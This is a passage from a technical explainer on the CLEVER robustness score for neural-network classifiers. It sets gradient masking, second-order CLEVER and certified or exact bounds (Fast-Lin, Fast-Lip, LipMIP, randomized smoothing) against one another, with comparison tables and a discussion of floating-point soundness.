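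Weng and colleagues say that BPDA lets CLEVER measure a network's "intrinsic" robustness, which is in effect the robustness of the network behind the transformation. This can help a designer who wants to know whether the network itself has improved, but it does not estimate a lower bound for the whole system. The original theorem does not cover the whole system either, because the system contains jumps.

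In principle, BPDA could also help with saturated hidden units. Athalye and colleagues note that it works on differentiable networks whose gradients are not useful, and Brendel and Bethge did something similar when they computed gradients with less steep sigmoids. Their one-step attack needed only the sign of each slope, but CLEVER needs the size, which depends on how much the user flattens the sigmoid. The method provides no way to determine the right amount.

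### Masking that nobody knows about

BPDA is a practical way to deal with a staircase the user knows about, and Goodfellow had conceded that this was possible. His remaining objection was that users may not know they have a problem, and Weng and colleagues do not propose a test for it. They write that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails". But when a unit saturates, backpropagation returns zero without an error, so users have to recognise the failure themselves.

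Athalye and colleagues had already listed some warning signs of gradient masking. Masking is likely if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, or if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, and raising the limit should increase an attack's success rate. If either doesn't happen, something is wrong with the attack.

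A CLEVER user could run these checks before trusting a score, but the result would then depend on attacks again, which CLEVER was designed to avoid. Athalye and colleagues also warn that the signs may not cover every case. For example, the bounded-ReLU network would have passed the test for a 100 per cent success rate even though its scores were too high.

### Second-order CLEVER

The GlobalSIP paper also introduces a second version of the score, which uses the slope at the image and the rate at which the slope can change nearby. That rate comes from the Hessian, the matrix of the margin's second derivatives. For a twice-differentiable margin g, Taylor's theorem gives

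g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + ∇g(x₀)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(x₀ + sδ)δ,

where H is the Hessian at some point between the image and the changed image, and s is between 0 and 1. Let γ be the margin at the image, b the norm of the gradient there, and a the largest norm of the Hessian within the ball. Both terms that contain δ can reduce the margin, but only by a limited amount:

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖².

The right-hand side reaches zero at

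‖δ‖ = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a,

so no smaller change can make the rival class win. As before, the guarantee cannot exceed R.

If γ = 1, b = 10 and a = 50, the square root is √200, or about 14.14, and the bound is 4.14/50, or about 0.083. At that distance, the initial slope lowers the margin by 0.83 and the curvature lowers it by the other 0.17. The first-order bound would be lower, at 1/20 = 0.05, if the gradient norm reached 20 somewhere in the ball, and higher, at 1/11 or about 0.091, if the norm never exceeded 11.

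The new bound has one advantage, in that b is the slope at the image itself, whereas CLEVER's random samples give little information about slopes close to the image. But a is still a maximum over the whole ball, and Weng and colleagues estimate it from samples, as they did L. For the L2 norm, they find the size of each Hessian by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. They then fit an extreme value distribution to the largest results.

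They compared the two scores on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh units and 72.6 per cent validation accuracy. Each estimate used 100 batches of 200 samples.

| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | CW distortion | Images with a higher second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.310 | 46% |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.264 | 24% |
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.101 | 82% |

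Neither version was consistently higher. Where the second-order score was higher, it exceeded the first-order score by an average of 44 to 68 per cent, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues treat such increases as improvements. That would be right if both scores were proven lower bounds, but they are estimates, and the larger one may simply have the larger error. All the average scores are between 14 and 26 per cent of the CW distortions, so there is no sign that saturated tanh units inflated the scores in this ordinary network.

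Second-order CLEVER does not solve the masking problem. On a staircase function, the computed gradient at the image and every sampled Hessian are zero, so a and b are both zero. The estimated margin stays at γ no matter how far the input moves, and only the cap R limits the score. Replacing the jumps with narrow, smooth ramps would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but the samples could miss the ramps' very high curvature just as they could miss their slopes.

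The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks either. Their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, so the estimate of a would be zero and the score would be γ/b, as if the slope never changed. The theorem does cover sigmoid networks, but saturation can still make the estimate wrong. The second derivative of a sigmoid is σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), which is also zero when the computer rounds σ to 1.

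## How have sampled estimates compared with exact and certified values?

In April 2018, the same month as Goodfellow's note, some of the researchers behind CLEVER published two methods that prove a lower bound on the minimal perturbation. Other researchers later found a way to compute the Lipschitz constant exactly for small networks. On the smallest networks tested, the average CLEVER score was a little over half the true minimal perturbation, so it understated robustness. In another test, however, CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant was 37 per cent too low, which makes the score too high.

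### Proving a lower bound

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip. Four of its eight authors had also worked on CLEVER.

Fast-Lin starts from a ball of radius ε around the image and works out the range of inputs, from l to u, that each ReLU unit can receive. A unit whose range lies entirely on one side of zero behaves linearly and needs no approximation. If the range includes both signs, Fast-Lin encloses the unit between two parallel lines:

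u/(u − l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

For a range from −1 to 3, the lines are 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). At y = 0 the unit outputs 0, and the lines give 0 and 0.75. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the ranges for the first layer from the ball.
2. Replace each uncertain unit with its lower line where a larger output would raise the margin, and with its upper line where it would reduce the margin.
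3. Find the ranges for the next layer in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
4. This gives a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. Its lowest value in the ball is its value at the image minus ε times the dual norm of its coefficients.
5. If that value is positive, no change up to ε can make the rival class win. Search for the largest ε that passes.

Fast-Lin's drawback is that its bound is loose. Suppose the margin is 1 + ReLU(x) and the image is at x = 0. The margin never falls below 1, so no change to the image can alter the answer. But for inputs between −ε and ε, Fast-Lin replaces the ReLU with the lower line x/2. It can therefore prove only that the margin is at least 1 − ε/2, and it stops certifying at ε = 2. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

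Fast-Lip uses CLEVER's formula, the margin divided by L, but replaces the sampled estimate of L with a proven upper limit. Each slope in a ReLU network is a sum of contributions from the units that are switched on. Suppose the units that are always on contribute 3 to the slope for one pixel, and two units that may be on or off contribute 2 and −1 when they are on. The slope then lies between 2 and 5, so its size is at most 5. Fast-Lip finds this limit for every pixel and takes the norm of the results to get its limit on L. This is usually larger than the true L, since there may be no single input that reaches the limit for every pixel at once. Overestimating L makes the robustness bound too low, but it is still a valid lower bound.

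Goodfellow's narrow ramps would not inflate these bounds. Two ReLU units can form a ramp, and both are uncertain if the ramp lies inside the ball, so Fast-Lip counts the full slope however narrow the ramp is. Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip don't cover the saturated sigmoid units in his more practical example. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes a successor, CROWN, that handles sigmoid and tanh units.

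### Scores next to exact values

Weng and colleagues used Reluplex to find the true minimal perturbation. Reluplex is an exact solver that works only on very small networks and, in their tests, only for the L∞ norm. They ran it on two MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. The figures are averages over 100 images.

| Layers | Target | Fast-Lin (proved) | CLEVER (estimated) | Exact | CW (attack) |
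|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runner-up | 0.0191 | 0.0235 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 |
| 2 | Random | 0.0309 | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 2 | Least likely | 0.0448 | 0.0662 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 |
| 3 | Runner-up | 0.0158 | 0.0223 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 |
| 3 | Random | 0.0229 | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 3 | Least likely | 0.0304 | 0.0566 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 |

CLEVER's averages were 53 to 57 per cent of the exact values, and Fast-Lin's were 29 to 46 per cent. CLEVER was closer to the exact values in every row, but its estimates came without a guarantee, and the paper's tables list it as "uncertified".

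This is the best direct evidence that CLEVER scores can be low enough to serve as lower bounds, but it is limited. The average score can be low enough even when the scores for some images are too high. There are also no exact values for the L2 norm, where some of the original paper's average scores exceeded the CW distortion.

In the L2 norm, LP-Full, a certified method that solves an optimisation problem at every layer, gave a larger average bound than CLEVER's estimate in four of the six settings. For the runner-up class on the two-layer network, the bound was 0.564 and CLEVER's estimate was 0.462. LP-Full took 21 to 77 seconds per image, compared with a few milliseconds for Fast-Lin. Reluplex took 5 to 13 hours per image on the three-layer network.

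On larger networks the proved bounds fell far behind. These are averages for random target classes in the L2 norm:

| Network | Fast-Lin | CLEVER | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.633 | 1.284 | 1.878 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.439 | 1.244 | 2.039 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.189 | 1.423 | 1.892 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.077 | 0.640 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.041 | 0.586 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.059 | 0.515 | 0.973 |

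For the six-layer network, these results show only that the average minimal perturbation is between 0.041 and 0.764. CLEVER's estimate of 0.586 could be too low, nearly right or more than ten times too high. Users would most want an estimate in cases like this, where nobody can check its accuracy.

A better algorithm is unlikely to close the gap for every network. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always approximate the minimal L1 perturbation to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 units, that factor is about 9.

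Proved bounds are still useful for judging defences. On a three-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lin's average L∞ bound for the runner-up class was 0.018 without a defence, 0.027 with defensive distillation and 0.147 with adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples. Gradient masking cannot make these bounds falsely high, because Fast-Lin proves each one, but part of the increase may come from the bound being tighter on the defended network.

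### Checking the Lipschitz estimate itself

The unsafe error for CLEVER is an estimate of L that is too low, because the score then overstates robustness.

Jordan and Dimakis compared CLEVER's estimates with exact values in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*. Their method, LipMIP, represents each ReLU unit's state as a 0-or-1 variable and writes the network's output and gradient as linear constraints. A standard solver then finds the largest gradient norm that satisfies them. This can take exponential time, so they used small networks. One set of networks had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and they computed L for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The other set took ten inputs from synthetic data, and they computed L over the whole unit hypercube.

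| Method | Error in L, MNIST | Error in L, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | +388% |

An L that is 37 per cent too low makes the score 59 per cent too high, unless the cap applies. These MNIST networks had no added defence, so CLEVER can substantially overstate robustness even without deliberate gradient masking. The extrapolation from extreme value theory barely helped on MNIST and overshot on the synthetic data. Fast-Lip's errors were larger, but they never overstated robustness. CLEVER was not especially quick at this scale, taking 21 seconds on MNIST compared with 69 for the exact answer.

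A later comparison was more favourable to CLEVER on average. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) introduced lipDT, a method that computes an interval guaranteed to contain L despite rounding errors. They trained networks with one input and one output to fit eleven data points, and computed L over the range from −5 to 5. CLEVER's estimates were almost always slightly too low, by about 1 per cent on average.

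CLEVER also produced outliers. For a network with 3,000 hidden units, it returned an L of about 127 after 251 rounds of training, compared with less than 4 for every other round. The true value was about 2.45. No sampled gradient can be larger than the true maximum, so the error probably came from the fitted curve. It would make a score about 52 times too low, which is the safe direction, but someone tracking robustness during training would have seen a collapse that never happened. Zhou and colleagues point out that without a validated method, a user could not have told whether the jump was real.

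The 1 per cent average is weak evidence about images, because half a million samples cover the range of a single input densely, while an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs. The same paper includes an MNIST network on which CLEVER's error was less than a millionth, but only in a tiny region, of radius 0.001. lipDT found L there without having to divide the region, which suggests that the gradient hardly varied and that almost any sample would have given the right answer.

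Exact methods have since become more general, but they still require a lot of computation. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) computes L for any p-norm by repeatedly splitting the input region until each unit stays on or stays off throughout every part that matters. On a network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 30 units, its first upper limit for the L2 norm took 0.2 seconds and was about seven times too large, while the exact value took 79 seconds.

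### Estimates, statistical guarantees and proofs

Huang and colleagues list CLEVER among the methods with statistical guarantees, which they define as guarantees that put a quantitative limit on the error of a claim. CLEVER does not meet this definition, because it gives a point estimate with no limit on its error.

Randomized smoothing does provide one. It adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, no change smaller than

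σΦ⁻¹(p)

in the L2 norm can alter the most common answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the samples show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that p is at least 0.99. The guaranteed radius is then 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, and the chance that the sampling has produced an invalid guarantee is at most one in a thousand.

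Randomized smoothing and CLEVER both rely on random samples, but smoothing estimates a proportion and CLEVER estimates a maximum. Standard statistics can bound the error of an estimated proportion for any network. A region that fills a hundred-millionth of the space can change a proportion by at most a hundred-millionth, but it can change a maximum by any amount. Smoothing also doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate its result. However, its guarantee covers the smoothed classifier and not the original network, and the smoothed classifier has to classify many noisy copies of every image.

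Fast-Lin's bound has a deterministic proof, so it has no failure probability as long as the mathematics describes the network correctly and the software implements that mathematics correctly.

### What certified methods can handle now

In 2018, Fast-Lin could handle networks of up to about seven layers and ten thousand units. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that researchers have recently applied Lipschitz-based certification to models with a billion parameters. The method uses the weights of each layer to compute an upper bound on L for the whole input space. It then certifies an image if the margin exceeds Lε for every rival class, which takes milliseconds.

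The approach works best on networks trained for it. In 2018, Weng and colleagues tried a similar calculation on ordinary networks, multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it gave an average L2 bound of about 0.0003 for random targets, two hundred times lower than Fast-Lin's. Murray's image models, by contrast, came from a training method designed to make them certifiable. A designer who can retrain a network therefore has much better options than in 2018, but someone assessing an existing large network may still get a proved bound too low to be useful.

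### Rounding is a problem for proofs too

Most proofs assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round. Zhou and colleagues showed that rounding can make even an exact method inaccurate. They chose a region with a radius of 10⁻⁷ where two units of a tiny network switch on or off. The true local Lipschitz constant, L, was 0.323, but the software for LipMIP and Fast-Lip returned 0.041, which is 87 per cent too low. CLEVER's estimate of 0.282 was much closer. The problem lessened as the region grew.

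Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight well-known verifiers, some in several configurations, on networks they designed to behave differently once deployed. Every configuration failed at least two of the four tests, certifying images that the deployed network could misclassify. Szász and colleagues conclude that none of these verifiers is sound for deployed networks, even if its proof about the exact network is correct. They offer no remedy, but expect a sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the hardware and software that run the network.

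Murray examined a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has a formally verified implementation. He searched for certified images that a network using 32-bit arithmetic would misclassify after an allowed change. On three normally trained networks, he found none at the usual radii and some at radii of about two millionths or less. But when he assumed that an attacker had chosen the weights, he refuted 0.25 per cent of the certificates on MNIST, 2.5 per cent on Fashion MNIST and 7.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. His search could have missed other failures.

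Murray accepts the point behind Goodfellow's finite-precision argument, that a network running in floating-point arithmetic is not Lipschitz continuous. He keeps the L of the network in exact arithmetic and separately calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the ball. The margin then has to exceed Lε plus this rounding allowance. The stricter test lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of them. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that runs the test is not verified.

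### How researchers describe CLEVER

Later researchers generally treat CLEVER as a useful estimate, not a certificate. Bhowmick and colleagues call it "heuristic", and Zhou and colleagues class it as scalable but not validated. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan take the same view in their 2026 survey.

Huang and colleagues address the dispute most directly. They cite Goodfellow and write that CLEVER can only approximate the lower bound statistically and so has "a soundness problem". They do not mention gradient masking or the BPDA reply in their entry on the score.
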